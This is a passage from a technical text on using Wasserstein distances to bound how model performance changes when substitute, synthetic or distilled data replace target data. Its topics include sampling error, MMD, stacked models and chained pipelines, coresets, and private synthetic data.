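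Real data are often less varied than their number of coordinates suggests. Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on intrinsic dimension, which they define by how many small balls are needed to cover nearly all of the data. If halving the diameter of the balls multiplies their number by about 2^s, the intrinsic dimension is s, and when s is above 2 the error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/s). Images with 3,072 pixel values that vary in only five independent ways would have the rate for five dimensions. The corresponding lower bound holds for any choice of n points, so even the best small training set remains some distance from a distribution of high intrinsic dimension.

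The rate can also change as the sample grows. Suppose the data form m tight clusters of radius r, in a space of diameter at most 1. Weed and Bach prove that the average error is at most 12√(m/n) until the sample size n reaches m/(2r)². With ten clusters of radius 0.01, this fast rate lasts up to 25,000 examples, where the bound is 0.24. With more data, most of the remaining error comes from detail within the clusters, and the error can shrink more slowly, at the rate for the full dimension.

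### Splitting one dataset in two

The intrinsic dimension of a collection of scans isn't known in advance, but we can gauge sampling error without it by splitting the target data at random into two halves and measuring the distance between them. Both halves come from the same distribution, so the true distance is zero and any measured distance is sampling error. Each half should be as large as the samples used to compare the hospitals, because smaller samples have larger errors. All scans from one patient should go in the same half.

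Suppose the W1 distance is 0.62 between samples of 5,000 target scans and 5,000 substitute scans, and 0.50 between two random samples of 5,000 target scans. The difference, 0.12, estimates a lower bound on W1(P,Q), because such differences are at most W1(P,Q) on average. Papp and Sherlock prove this for the Wasserstein-2 distance, and the argument also works for W1. If each substitute scan is drawn jointly with a new target scan from the optimal transport plan between P and Q, the two resulting samples are at most W1(P,Q) apart on average. Replacing one with the other therefore changes the average distance to a third sample by at most W1(P,Q).

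The true distance is then probably between about 0.12 and 0.62. A performance bound has to use 0.62, plus the small correction for chance, even though most of the 0.62 may be sampling error. Using 0.12 would make the bound smaller but invalid.

In high dimensions this range can be very wide. Chen and Xia simulated normal distributions in 70 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Two random draws from the same distribution are typically √140, or 11.83, apart. Shifting one distribution by 1 raises the typical distance only to √141, or 11.87. With one example from each distribution, the estimate would be about 11.87 for a true distance of 1, and subtracting the split-half distance would leave only 0.04. Larger samples allow closer matches, but in 70 dimensions the estimate improves very slowly.

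Subtracting squares works much better in this case, because √(141 − 140) is exactly 1. Chen and Xia's DataShifts algorithm uses this kind of correction, and in their simulations it stayed accurate when the uncorrected estimate was far too high. But those simulations only shifted the mean. Papp and Sherlock give an example of two normal distributions with the same mean but different spreads, whose squared Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.42. With one example per sample, subtracting the average of the two within-distribution terms gives zero. They prove that subtracting only one of these terms gives an upper limit on average if the best way of turning one distribution into the other never moves two points farther apart. They expect this condition to be "typically unverifiable in practice".

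### Sliced distances and maximum mean discrepancy

Two other measures are cheaper to compute, and their sampling errors shrink like n^(−1/2) in any dimension. However, they require stronger assumptions about the loss:

| Measure | Computing time for n examples | What must hold before it bounds the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact W1 | About n³ | The loss is Lipschitz |
| Cost of Sinkhorn's plan | About n² per round | The loss is Lipschitz |
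| Sliced Wasserstein distance | About n · log n per direction | The loss is an average of Lipschitz functions of single directions |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | About n² | The loss has a known, finite norm for the chosen kernel |

The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the data onto many random lines, computes W1 on each line by sorting, and averages the results. Projection never increases the distance between two points, so the sliced distance is at most W1 and can be much smaller. If Q is P shifted by 1 in 100 dimensions, W1 is 1 but the sliced distance is about 0.08, because most random lines are nearly perpendicular to the shift. If the loss varies along the direction of the shift, it could change by far more than L times 0.08. If the expected loss for an input depends on only one known direction, such as the score of a linear model, computing W1 along that direction alone is better.

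Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k(x,x′), which measures how similar two examples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. MMD compares the average similarity within each distribution to the average similarity between them:

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. There is no transport problem to solve. Vayer and Gribonval (2021), in *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning*, set out the parallel with W1. Both are the largest difference in averages over a class of functions. For W1 the class contains all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1, and for MMD it contains the functions whose norm, a measure of roughness that depends on the kernel, is at most 1.

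If the expected loss for an input has norm B, then under covariate shift the fixed-model gap is at most B · MMD. But B is hard to find and may be infinite. With the Gaussian kernel, B is infinite unless the expected loss is smooth, and the loss of a ReLU network usually has kinks. Anjidani and colleagues estimate B by fitting a smooth function to the model's observed losses, but they say the result is not a certified upper bound.

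A Lipschitz constant cannot replace B. Suppose P has all its mass at 0, while Q has 99% of its mass at 0 and 1% at 100. Then W1 is 1, and the expected value of the loss |x| differs by 1 between P and Q. But with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, MMD is only 0.014, because the kernel has almost the same value at distance 100 as at distance 10. Vayer and Gribonval prove that MMD can bound the Wasserstein distance only for restricted classes of distributions, and even then the bound may be proportional to a fractional power of MMD. If that power is ½, reducing MMD by a factor of 100 reduces the bound only by a factor of 10.

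## Stacked models

Many systems pass data through several trained models. A hospital might use one network to turn scans into features and another to turn the features into a diagnosis. Substitute data can affect any of these parts, and what to measure depends on which part changes:

| Situation | What to measure | Condition for a bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed encoder, head trained on Q | W1 between feature-label pairs | The head's loss is Lipschitz, and the features come from the model's own encoder |
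| Encoder retrained on Q, head unchanged | Average difference between old and new features on the same input | The head's loss is Lipschitz |
| Chain of stages | Each stage's own error and Lipschitz constant | Small changes in a stage's input cause small changes in its output |
| Several predictors combined | W1 between all the predictions together, with labels | The loss is Lipschitz in the predictions |

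### A fixed encoder with a new head

Let g be an encoder that stays the same and h a head that developers train on Q. Write P_g for the distribution of the pair (g(x), y) when (x, y) follows P, and Q_g for the same under Q. The head sees the scan x only through its features g(x), so the model's loss on (x, y) is a function of (g(x), y) alone. Hence

R_P(h∘g) = E_{P_g}[ℓ(h(u), y)],

where u stands for the features, and the same holds for Q. The two expected losses are averages of one function over P_g and Q_g, so the fixed-model bound applies directly:

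|R_P(h∘g) − R_Q(h∘g)| ≤ L_head · W1(P_g,Q_g).

L_head is the Lipschitz constant of the head's loss with respect to the distance between feature-label pairs. The encoder's own Lipschitz constant does not appear in the bound, and the encoder need not be invertible or even continuous. If it gives a healthy and a diseased scan the same features, no head can tell them apart, but P_g then includes both diagnoses for those features and the bound still holds.

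The distance has to include the labels. In Zhao and colleagues' example, where the features match but the labels are reversed, the distance between feature-label pairs is 0.5, not zero, if changing a label counts as a distance of 1.

For a linear head with cross-entropy loss, a valid Lipschitz constant is easy to compute. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is a weighted average of the differences between the other classes' weight vectors and the correct class's. For a fixed label, the constant is therefore at most the largest distance between two weight vectors. If the weight vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 4), this distance is 5, while multiplying the spectral norm by √2 gives 5.66. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2023), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, prove the bound when transport cannot change labels, and keep the constant small by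 penalising large gradients during training. The penalty applies only at the training points, so it doesn't guarantee that the constant holds elsewhere.

Measuring distance on an encoder's features instead of on raw inputs can tighten the bound considerably. Suppose a scan has two numbers, anatomy and brightness, and the scans at two hospitals differ only by 5 units of brightness. The encoder keeps the anatomy and drops the brightness, and the loss changes by at most 2 per unit of anatomy. The bound is 2 × 5 = 10 on raw scans but zero on features, which equals the true gap in loss.

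If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L_g, the distance between two scans' features is at most L_g times the distance between the scans. When the weight on label differences is rescaled to match, the feature bound is never larger than a raw-input bound that uses the product L_head · L_g, but it can be larger than one that uses the exact constant of the whole model. For example, if the encoder multiplies brightness by 100 and the head ignores brightness, the features are 500 apart and the feature bound is 1,000, while the raw-input bound is still 10. Both bounds are valid, so one can compute both and use the smaller.

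The argument for training also applies here. The new head's training gap, measured against the best head on the same encoder, is at most 2L_head · W1(P_g,Q_g). A hospital that could also retrain the encoder might do better than that best head.

### Features from a different encoder

The proof fails if the features come from an encoder that the model does not use, which can happen with TRACE's image features. Suppose the encoder's features do not depend on brightness, but the model diagnoses by brightness alone. The feature distance between the two hospitals could then be zero while the model's error rate rises from 0% at one to 100% at the other.

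A separate encoder φ can still give a valid bound if the model's loss changes at a limited rate as φ's features change. For example, if φ has an inverse with Lipschitz constant K, a loss with Lipschitz constant L in the scan has a constant of at most L · K in the features. However, an image network that compresses a scan to a few hundred numbers usually has no such inverse.

The same problem arises within a single model when information bypasses the layer being compared. If the head also takes the patient's age from a record as input, the distance must include age. In a network with skip connections, every path from input to output must pass through the compared layer.

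### Bounding the loss on a related task

Mehra and colleagues extend the feature bound to tasks with different classes. They start from a reference task, such as classifying ImageNet photographs, for which a head already exists on a shared encoder. The reference plays the role of Q here. They transform it in three steps:

- Reweight the reference classes, so that irrelevant ones count for less.
- Turn each reference class j into target class i with probability B_ij.
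- Apply an invertible linear map to the features, and its inverse in front of the head. This changes no predictions.

Relabelling can raise the cross-entropy loss. When a label changes from reference class j to target class i, the loss rises by at most −log B_ij, because the transformed head gives class i at least B_ij times the probability that the original head gave class j. The average of this bound is H, the conditional entropy of the new labels given the old ones. For example, wolves might become dogs, lions become cats, and bees become either with equal probability. If bees make up 10% of the reweighted data, H is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07.

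The transformed head therefore has an expected loss on the transformed data of at most the reweighted reference loss plus H. The fixed-model bound carries this over to the target, and the best head for the target does at least as well as the transformed one. Writing Q\*_g for the transformed feature-label distribution,

best loss on P ≤ reweighted reference loss + H + L_head · W1(Q\*_g,P_g).

Mehra and colleagues call the right-hand side task-relatedness, with lower values meaning more closely related tasks. The proof also bounds the loss of the transformed head, so the guarantee covers a head not trained on the target. The linear map has to be invertible, but the encoder does not. A map that shrinks the features makes the head steeper, so L_head must be valid for the transformed head.

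In experiments with image and text encoders, the gaps between the bound and the actual losses were small. In most of these experiments, reference classes were matched to target classes at random, which sets H to zero, and only the linear map was learned. The results therefore provide little evidence about the reweighting and relabelling steps.

The digit-recognition results are also less informative than the small gaps between bound and loss make them appear. With features from CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, and MNIST digits as the reference, the bound for USPS digits was 2.46 and the actual loss was 2.02. For MNIST-M, a coloured version of MNIST, the figures were 2.48 and 2.20. But giving all ten digits equal probability guarantees a loss of 2.30, which is lower than both bounds. The actual losses are high for features on which a linear head classified about 98% of MNIST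 digits correctly, probably because the gradient penalty keeps the logits small.

The measure did better at ranking models. Across five pre-trained image networks, its correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning was −0.77, −0.97 and −0.72 on three target datasets. An existing score called LEEP did slightly better, with an average absolute correlation of 0.90 against 0.82. To save time, Mehra and colleagues replaced W1 with differences in means and covariances for this test. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder, which the theorem holds fixed. The correlations are therefore evidence for a selection method, not for the bound, and they come from only five networks per dataset. When predicted target labels replaced the true ones, the correlation for aircraft photographs weakened from −0.72 to −0.16.

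### Retraining the encoder under an unchanged head

If developers retrain the encoder on substitute data and leave the head as it was, performance can drop even when the new features have the same distribution as the old ones. For example, let the input x be −1 or 1 with equal probability, with label 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The old encoder outputs x and the new one outputs −x. Both outputs are −1 or 1 with equal probability, so the Wasserstein distance between their distributions is zero. Suppose the head predicts 1 for positive features and 0 for negative ones. Switching to the new encoder then lowers its accuracy from 100% to 0%.

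What matters is how much the output changes on the same input. Let g be the old encoder and g′ the new one. For each target example, the label stays the same and the features move by ‖g′(x) − g(x)‖, so

|R_P(h∘g′) − R_P(h∘g)| ≤ L_head · E_P‖g′(x) − g(x)‖.

If the head in the example predicts (1 + u)/2 from the feature u, and the loss is absolute error, then L_head is ½. The average difference between the encoders' outputs is 2, so the bound is 1, which equals the increase in loss.

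The hospital can compute the average difference by running target scans through both encoders, without labels. If it has measured the difference only on substitute scans, it can add (L_g + L_g′) · W1(P_X,Q_X) to get an upper bound for target scans, because the difference between the encoders changes at a rate of at most L_g + L_g′ as the scan changes.

Sign flips are a simple case of a common problem. Retraining the encoder can reorder or rotate its features without making them less useful, as with the swapped neurons in the section on training. Retraining the head fixes this and reduces the problem to the fixed-encoder case. Alternatively, one can fit a matrix that maps the new features onto the old ones for a set of unlabelled scans, then use the remaining difference on the target scans in the bound.

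Comparing two versions of any stage requires giving both the same input. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two modules that write literature reviews. When a fraction e of the required papers is available, module A scores 0.8e and module B scores 0.5e. In the modules' own pipelines, A receives 20% of the papers and scores 0.16, while B receives 40% and scores 0.20. B therefore appears better by 0.04, but A would be better by 0.15 if each received half the papers.

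The bound on this discrepancy multiplies each module's Lipschitz constant by the distance between its actual input and the common one, then adds the results. In the example, this gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.29, while the true discrepancy is 0.19. In a test on published systems, the bound held in all 420 comparisons when reports had a common length, but it was usually very loose. On scores between 0 and 1, the median bound was 0.955 and the median discrepancy was 0.060. The bound was vacuous in 44% of the comparisons.

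Developers with labelled target data can fine-tune the encoder and the head together. *Rethinking Resource Management in Edge Learning* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that a server pre-trains on general data for M rounds and smaller devices then fine-tune on task data for N rounds. By the fixed-model bound, switching datasets raises the expected loss by at most L · W1. This adds 2L · W1/((M + N)η) to the paper's upper bound on the average squared size of the loss gradient, where η is the learning rate. If L · W1 is 1 and η is 0.01, this term is 0.2 after 1,000 total rounds and 0.02 after 10,000.

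The choice of pre-training data can still matter after long training, because a small gradient means only that training has nearly stopped making progress, and the loss may still be high. The average also includes the pre-training rounds, so more pre-training alone shrinks the Wasserstein term, even if the gradient on the task stays large. Lyu and colleagues use the result to divide time and energy between the two phases.

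### Errors along a chain

In a longer chain, each stage adds an error of its own and passes on the errors of earlier stages. Let f_k be stage k of a reference system, such as one trained on target data, and f̂_k the stage actually in use. Run both systems on the same scan, and let v_k and v̂_k be their outputs after stage k. Adding and subtracting f_k(v̂_{k−1}) gives

v̂_k − v_k = [f̂_k(v̂_{k−1}) − f_k(v̂_{k−1})] + [f_k(v̂_{k−1}) − f_k(v_{k−1})].

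The first bracket compares two versions of the stage on the same input. Call its average size ε_k. The second bracket compares one stage on two inputs, so it is at most L_k times the distance between them, where L_k is the Lipschitz constant of f_k. If e_k is the average distance between the two systems' outputs after stage k, then

e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k · e_{k−1}.

Both systems start from the same scan, so e_0 is zero. With ε = 0.01 and L = 2 at every stage, the bound is 0.01 after one stage, 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 after two, and 0.07 after three. The Lipschitz constant makes a very large difference in longer chains:

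| L at every stage | After 1 stage | After 3 stages | After 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0175 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 10.23 |

The final value times the Lipschitz constant of the loss is an upper bound on the change in expected loss. If the two systems also receive different data, e_0 is the Wasserstein distance between their inputs, and every stage's constant multiplies it.

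In this derivation, ε_k is the stage's error on the inputs it receives in the running system, including any errors in those inputs. Developers more often test each stage on correct inputs. Adding and subtracting f̂_k(v_{k−1}) instead gives the same inequality for that case, but L_k must then be the Lipschitz constant of f̂_k, the stage in use. This version is usually more practical because developers have that stage and can analyse it.

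*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bound to argue for exact components. A stage that computes its function exactly has ε_k = 0, while a small error in a trained stage can grow at every later step. With L = 2, an error of 0.0001 per stage allows a total error of about 105 after twenty stages. But an exact stage does not remove earlier errors, and it can amplify them if its constant is above 1.

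They added a rule that an output inherits the limits of every trained component on the path that computes it, but not of components off that path. They tested this on a function of two coordinates that depends only on the distance from the origin. Their networks received that distance, computed exactly, and learned the rest. The average error was 0.049 on data like the training data and 0.046 at new angles, which do not affect the trained part. At new distances it rose to 4.88, compared with 2.42 for ordinary networks. The experiment supports the rule about paths but doesn't test the chain bound.

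Han and colleagues did test a chain bound, on artificial chains of four stages that they built from published biomedical reviews. They could not use existing systems, which do not let an outsider set the input of an intermediate stage. All distances were between 0 and 1:

| Stage | Observed distance | Smaller of two estimated bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.605 | 0.744 |
| Synthesis | 0.347 | 0.844 |
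| Organisation | 0.261 | 0.981 |
| Writing | 0.685 | 1.465 |

The bound gets looser at each stage, and by the last it is too loose to rule out any change in performance. After retrieval, it held for only 95% of the chains because Han and colleagues estimated the constants from high quantiles of observed data rather than proving them.

### Training on a model's own outputs

A chain can also consist of successive versions of one model. *WaSP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to solve differential equations without examples from a numerical solver. Exact training pairs are easy to make by choosing a solution and applying the equation to find the input that would produce it, but these inputs look unlike those of real problems. WaSP therefore moves the inputs towards the target distribution in steps. At each step, it takes the current network's solutions, applies the equation to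 find their exact inputs, and trains the network on these new pairs.

The network's proposals are imperfect, so the inputs it trains on differ from the intended ones. Let d_n be the Wasserstein distance between the two at step n, δ_n the distance from the intended inputs at step n to those at step n + 1, and ε_n the network's average error on its training inputs. The next intended inputs are at most d_n + δ_n away from the training inputs. If the network's error has Lipschitz constant K_err and the equation has constant K_eq, then

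d_{n+1} ≤ K_eq · [ε_n + K_err · (d_n + δ_n)].

When K_eq · K_err is above 1, taking smaller steps makes this bound worse. For example, if the product is 2, the training errors are zero and the total distance is 1, a single step gives a bound of 2, two steps give 3, and four give 7.5.

Liu and colleagues get a better bound by assuming that error rises slowly near the training data, in proportion to the distance raised to a power greater than 1. If the steps and training errors are small enough, the errors no longer compound, and the final bound depends on the worst single step. With a power of 2, halving every step cuts each step's contribution to a quarter. They acknowledge that nobody can measure the constants in this assumption, and they call the Lipschitz conditions unrealistic because differential equations can turn small errors in a solution into large errors in the input.

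In practice, WaSP measures the drift by applying the equation to proposed solutions and comparing the resulting inputs with the intended ones. The average difference is an upper limit on d_{n+1} that doesn't involve K_eq, and WaSP moves on only when this difference is small. The same check is possible in any chain where the input can be recovered from the output.

On three equations, two of them chaotic, WaSP had relative errors of 0.9%, 2.2% and 7.1%. The best competing method that also used no solver had errors of 3.3%, 20.8% and 32.3%. WaSP worked well on these equations, but Liu and colleagues did not compare its errors with a numerical value of the bound.

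### Labels, documents and text

The chain bound does not apply when a stage makes a discrete choice. A classifier that passes on a diagnosis instead of a probability has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at the decision boundary, as the zero-one error does. A tiny change in input can likewise change which ten documents a search engine returns, or lead a language model that always picks the most likely word to produce a different sentence.

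Han and colleagues allow for such jumps by adding a slack term ξ_k to each stage:

e_k ≤ ε_k + ξ_k + L_k · e_{k−1}.

Adding a slack of 0.05 per stage raises the bound in the three-stage example from 0.07 to 0.42. The constants also depend on how one compares texts. Han and colleagues found that outputs were farther apart than their inputs in 62 of 100 runs when they compared full-length reports, but in none when they cut the reports to a common length.

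When a threshold turns scores into labels, a label can change only if its score is within some distance t of the threshold or moves by at least t. If 5% of scores lie within 0.1 of the threshold and scores move by 0.002 on average, at most 2% of scores can move by 0.1 or more, so at most 7% of the labels change. Passing probabilities instead of labels to the next stage avoids this problem.

Another approach uses how often outputs differ and needs no Lipschitz constant. Suppose a system has three stages, and each gives a different output from its reference version on at most 1% of the inputs that stage receives in the reference system. The two systems' final outputs then differ in at most 3% of cases, and the expected loss changes by at most 3% of its range. This approach works well for diagnoses, but not for long texts, which are rarely identical word for word.

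For text that a model samples at random, one can compare probabilities instead. If two models' next-word distributions differ by at most 0.001 in total variation whenever the preceding text is the same, their distributions over 500-word texts differ by at most 0.5. Even a small difference per word therefore gives a weak guarantee for a long report.

The feature bound still applies when the discrete stage is fixed and only the data change, because the bound's proof does not require a continuous encoder. One can run both datasets through the stage and measure the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of outputs, with each output paired with its final label. The later stages must then have a Lipschitz constant with respect to the distance used between individual outputs.

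### Combining several predictors

In stacked generalization, a second-level model combines the predictions of several first-level models. If it takes a weighted average, with weight w_i on a predictor with Lipschitz constant L_i, the constant of the combination is at most

|w_1| · L_1 + |w_2| · L_2 + … + |w_m| · L_m.

When a stacked model is a weighted sum of predictors, its Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of each predictor's constant times the absolute value of its weight. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, this bound never exceeds the largest individual constant. Otherwise it can be much larger. For example, regression may give two nearly identical predictors weights of 5 and −4. These add up to 1, but if each predictor has a constant of 2, the bound is 5 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 18.

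If developers retrain the predictors and keep the weights, the average output changes by at most the weighted sum of the predictors' changes on the same inputs. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and average changes of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05, the output changes by at most 0.023 on average. This bound does not apply to a majority vote, because a vote is a discrete choice.

If the predictors stay fixed while the data change, the predictors together act as an encoder, and the feature bound applies to their joint predictions. Comparing each predictor's outputs separately can miss a difference between P and Q. Suppose two predictors each output −1 or 1 with equal probability, but always agree on Q and always disagree on P. Each predictor has the same output distribution on P and Q, but their average is 0 on P and either −1 or 1 on Q.

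A second-level model also trains on substitute data when it learns from predictions on the first-level models' own training cases. Suppose there are two classes, and model A has memorised its training labels but guesses at random on new cases, while model B is wrong 10% of the time on both training and new cases. A second-level model trained on the same cases will put all its weight on A and be wrong half the time on new cases, because the distribution of predictions on the training cases is a poor substitute for the distribution in use. Developers can avoid most of this problem by training the second-level model on predictions for cases that the first-level models have not seen.

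## Choosing substitute data before the task is known

Hospitals often assemble a dataset of scans before knowing how it will be used. Later projects might use it to detect tumours, estimate bone density or spot faulty images. In task-agnostic selection, the hospital chooses data that resemble a reference distribution P₀, such as that of its whole archive, hoping the data will suit all these projects.

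### One distance for many tasks

W1 suits this purpose because one distance limits the gap for every Lipschitz loss. Suppose W1(P₀,Q) is 0.02. If a later model's loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most 5, its expected losses on P₀ and Q differ by at most 0.1, whatever the model predicts. The same limit applies to a model trained on the selected data, and the training gap is at most 0.2.

By duality, W1 gives the smallest bound on performance change that holds for every loss with a given Lipschitz constant, so the dataset with the lowest W1 has the best worst-case guarantee across those tasks. Gonzalez, Fanti and Ramdas (2025) use this argument in *Private Evolution Converges* to justify W1 as a measure of how useful synthetic data will be.

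The guarantee concerns the reference distribution, which may differ from a later task's own target distribution P. By the triangle inequality,

W1(P,Q) ≤ W1(P,P₀) + W1(P₀,Q),

and selection can reduce only the last term. If the archive contains only adults, and a later project concerns children whose scans are 0.3 away, the bound has to use 0.32. The selected data can also represent a small group within the archive badly. If a later task concerns 2% of the archive's patients, the transport plan may spend its whole cost on them. Their scans then travel an average of 0.02/0.02 = 1, fifty times the overall distance.

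If labels for the later task don't exist yet, the hospital can compare only inputs. A small distance between inputs is then enough to guarantee a small change in performance only if label probabilities change slowly with the input (see the section on labels). Radiologists can label real scans once the task is known. A generated scan doesn't show a real patient, so a model or a person judging the image has to supply its label.

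### Placing a limited number of points

Suppose the hospital can use at most B examples. The selection problem is to choose points x₁, …, x_B, and weights that add up to 1, so that the weighted points are as close as possible to P₀ in W1. The points may come from a candidate pool, or an algorithm may create them.

The simplest case is the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with B = 10. Suppose the ten points are the midpoints of ten equal pieces, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The mass in each piece moves to its midpoint, over distances from 0 to 0.05 that average 0.025, so W1 is 0.025. No other set of ten points gives a smaller W1, because at most a share 20t of the interval lies within a distance t of any ten points. The average distance is therefore at least the integral of 1 − 20t from 0 to 0.05, which is 0.025.

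Ten random points with equal weights have an average W1 of about 0.10, four times that of the ten midpoints. For B random points, the average is roughly 0.31/√B, so it takes about 160 to match the ten midpoints. Much of the difference comes from the weights. Weighting each of the ten random points by the share of the interval closest to it reduces the average W1 to about 0.05.

In higher dimensions, careful placement helps less. Take the uniform distribution on a cube with sides of length 1, and use the max norm. The best arrangement is a grid, with one point at the centre of each small cube, and the argument about shares extends to show this. The table gives the number of grid points needed for a distance of 0.025, and the distance for the same number of random points with the best weights, ignoring small effects at the edges of the cube:

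| Dimension | Grid points for a distance of 0.025 | Distance with as many random points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 180 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 4 trillion | 0.026 |

With equal weights, the advantage of a grid over random points in one dimension grows like √B. Fournier and Guillin showed that in three or more dimensions, the distance for random points falls like B^(−1/d). The distance for a grid falls at the same rate, so placement improves it by at most a constant factor.

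Real data are rarely uniform, and choosing where to place the substitute points can help a great deal when the data form clusters. Suppose there are ten equally common clusters of radius 0.01, at least 1 apart. Placing one point at the centre of each gives a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.01 in any dimension. Ten random examples miss 3.5 clusters on average, so about 35% of the mass must move at least 1.

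### Wasserstein coresets

A coreset is a small weighted set of examples that stands in for a large dataset. Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Wasserstein Coresets*, create one by minimising the Wasserstein distance to the original data. Without a fairness constraint, their method repeats two steps:

- Assign each original example to the nearest coreset point, whose weight is then its share of the examples.
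- Move each point to the position with the lowest average cost to its examples.

If the cost is the sum of absolute differences between features, the new position is the median of each feature, and the method is the standard algorithm for k-medians clustering. With squared Euclidean distance, the new position is the mean and the method is k-means. Neither step raises the cost, but the algorithm can stop at an arrangement that is not the best.

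The fairness constraint requires each outcome to be about equally common in every group. If the target approval rate for loans is 40% and the tolerance is 10% of that rate, between 36% and 44% of each group's weight must be on approvals. The constraint is linear in the weights, so the method solves a linear program instead of assigning each example to its nearest coreset point. With 250 coreset points and 25 features, the method took about a second for 1,000 examples and nearly 14 hours for a million.

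Fairness of this kind moves the coreset away from the original data. Suppose two equally large groups have approval rates of 50% and 30%, and the coreset gives both a rate of 40% while keeping the groups equal in size. The transport plan has to match 10% of the mass with examples that have a different outcome or group. If examples that differ in either way are at least a distance c apart, W1 is at least 0.1c, however many points the coreset has.

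In tests on four datasets, small networks trained on these coresets traded off accuracy and fairness at least as well as networks trained on competing coresets. The trade-off was steeper when Xiong and colleagues put 16 coreset examples in a prompt asking GPT-4 to predict people's incomes. Adding the examples reduced the disparity between men and women from 0.42 to 0.27 and accuracy from 76.5% to 65.2%.

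Xiong and colleagues' theorem limits how much a network's average output can differ between the coreset and the original data. It applies to a network trained on the coreset, but it does not limit the difference in loss. A network can have the correct average output and still get every case wrong, for example when half the labels are 0 and half are 1. Xiong and colleagues explain that standard results about learning from samples do not apply, because coreset points are not drawn independently. The comparison of losses still applies because it does not assume independence. With the weighted coreset as Q and labels included in the distance, the training gap relative to the original dataset is at most 2L · W1 + ε.

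### Distilling images with Wasserstein barycentres

Dataset distillation creates a few synthetic examples that can replace a large training set. WMDD, a method from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Distillation via the Wasserstein Metric*, does this for images:

1. Train a classifier on all the real images.
2. Record each image's features just before the classifier's final layer. For each class, also record the means and variances of the inputs to the network's normalisation layers.
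3. For each class, find m points in feature space, with weights, that are as close as possible to the class's features in Wasserstein-2 distance.
4. Starting from m initial images per class, adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the images' features match those points and their layer statistics match the recorded ones.
5. Train a new network on the weighted synthetic images.

A Wasserstein barycentre of several distributions is the distribution with the lowest average squared Wasserstein-2 distance to them. WMDD's third step finds the barycentre of a single distribution, using a limited number of points. Because the points' weights can be chosen freely and the distance is squared, this is again the k-means problem in feature space.

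On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1,280 training images per class, WMDD was more accurate than the best competing method at every size:

| Synthetic images per class | WMDD | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 32.1% |
| 50 | 57.6% | 53.5% |
| 100 | 60.7% | 58.0% |

The same network reached 63.1% when trained on all the real images, so 100 synthetic images per class came within 2.4 percentage points.

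Wasserstein matching accounts for only part of this success, and recording layer statistics separately for each class mattered more. With ten images per class, replacing Wasserstein matching with an ordinary classification loss lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 36.4%. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded the statistics for the whole dataset, accuracy was 26.8% with Wasserstein matching and 35.9% with the classification loss.

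WMDD is also not fully task-agnostic, because its features come from a classifier trained on the ImageNet classes and may leave out information that doesn't help separate those classes. A small distance between features guarantees nothing about performance on a later task that depends on the missing information. Even on the original task, the synthetic images suited some architectures better than others. With 50 images per class, a larger network of the same family reached 62.6% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for a small vision transformer.

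WMDD is based on the fixed-model bound. To apply it to the trained model, Liu and colleagues assume that this model's expected loss on the synthetic data is close to zero, so L · W1 limits its loss on real data. This reasoning is valid if L is a Lipschitz constant for the trained model's loss. But WMDD measures distance on the first classifier's features, and the new network computes its own. The bound therefore also requires the new network's loss to change slowly with the first classifier's features (see the section on stacked models). Liu and colleagues calculate neither L nor the resulting bound in their experiments.

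### Private synthetic data

A hospital that cannot share its scans may be able to share synthetic ones. Differential privacy limits what the synthetic data can reveal about any one patient. If two datasets differ in a single record, the probability of any output from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other, plus a small number δ. Further analysis of the output cannot weaken this guarantee, so other researchers can train any number of models on the synthetic data.

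Private Evolution produces such data with the help of a generator trained on public data:

1. Generate an initial synthetic dataset without using the private records.
2. Create several variations of each synthetic example.
3. Let each private record vote for the variation nearest to it, and add random noise to the vote counts.
4. Draw a new synthetic dataset in proportion to the noisy counts, and return to the second step.

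Gonzalez and colleagues prove that, for n private records with d coordinates, the expected W1 between the private and synthetic datasets is at most about

d · D · (√log(1/δ)/(nε))^(1/d),

apart from logarithmic factors, where D is the largest distance between two records. An earlier analysis had assumed that the private dataset contained many copies of every record. The new result does not need this assumption, but in high dimensions its bound falls as slowly as sampling error does.

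The algorithm in the theorem also differs slightly from the one used in practice. Noise can make some vote counts negative, so the counts no longer form a probability distribution. The version in the proof solves a linear program to find the closest distribution. The practical version drops every count below a threshold and rescales the rest, which is faster but can discard all the votes. The version in the proof also creates variations by adding random noise of chosen sizes, whereas practical systems use an image or text generator to produce similar examples.

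When the substitute data come from the analysed algorithm, the W1 guarantee extends to any model trained on them whose loss is Lipschitz, because W1 limits how much the model's average loss can differ between the substitute and private data. The resulting bound compares the trained model with the best model for the private dataset. To compare it with the best model for the whole patient population, the bound must also include the private dataset's sampling error.

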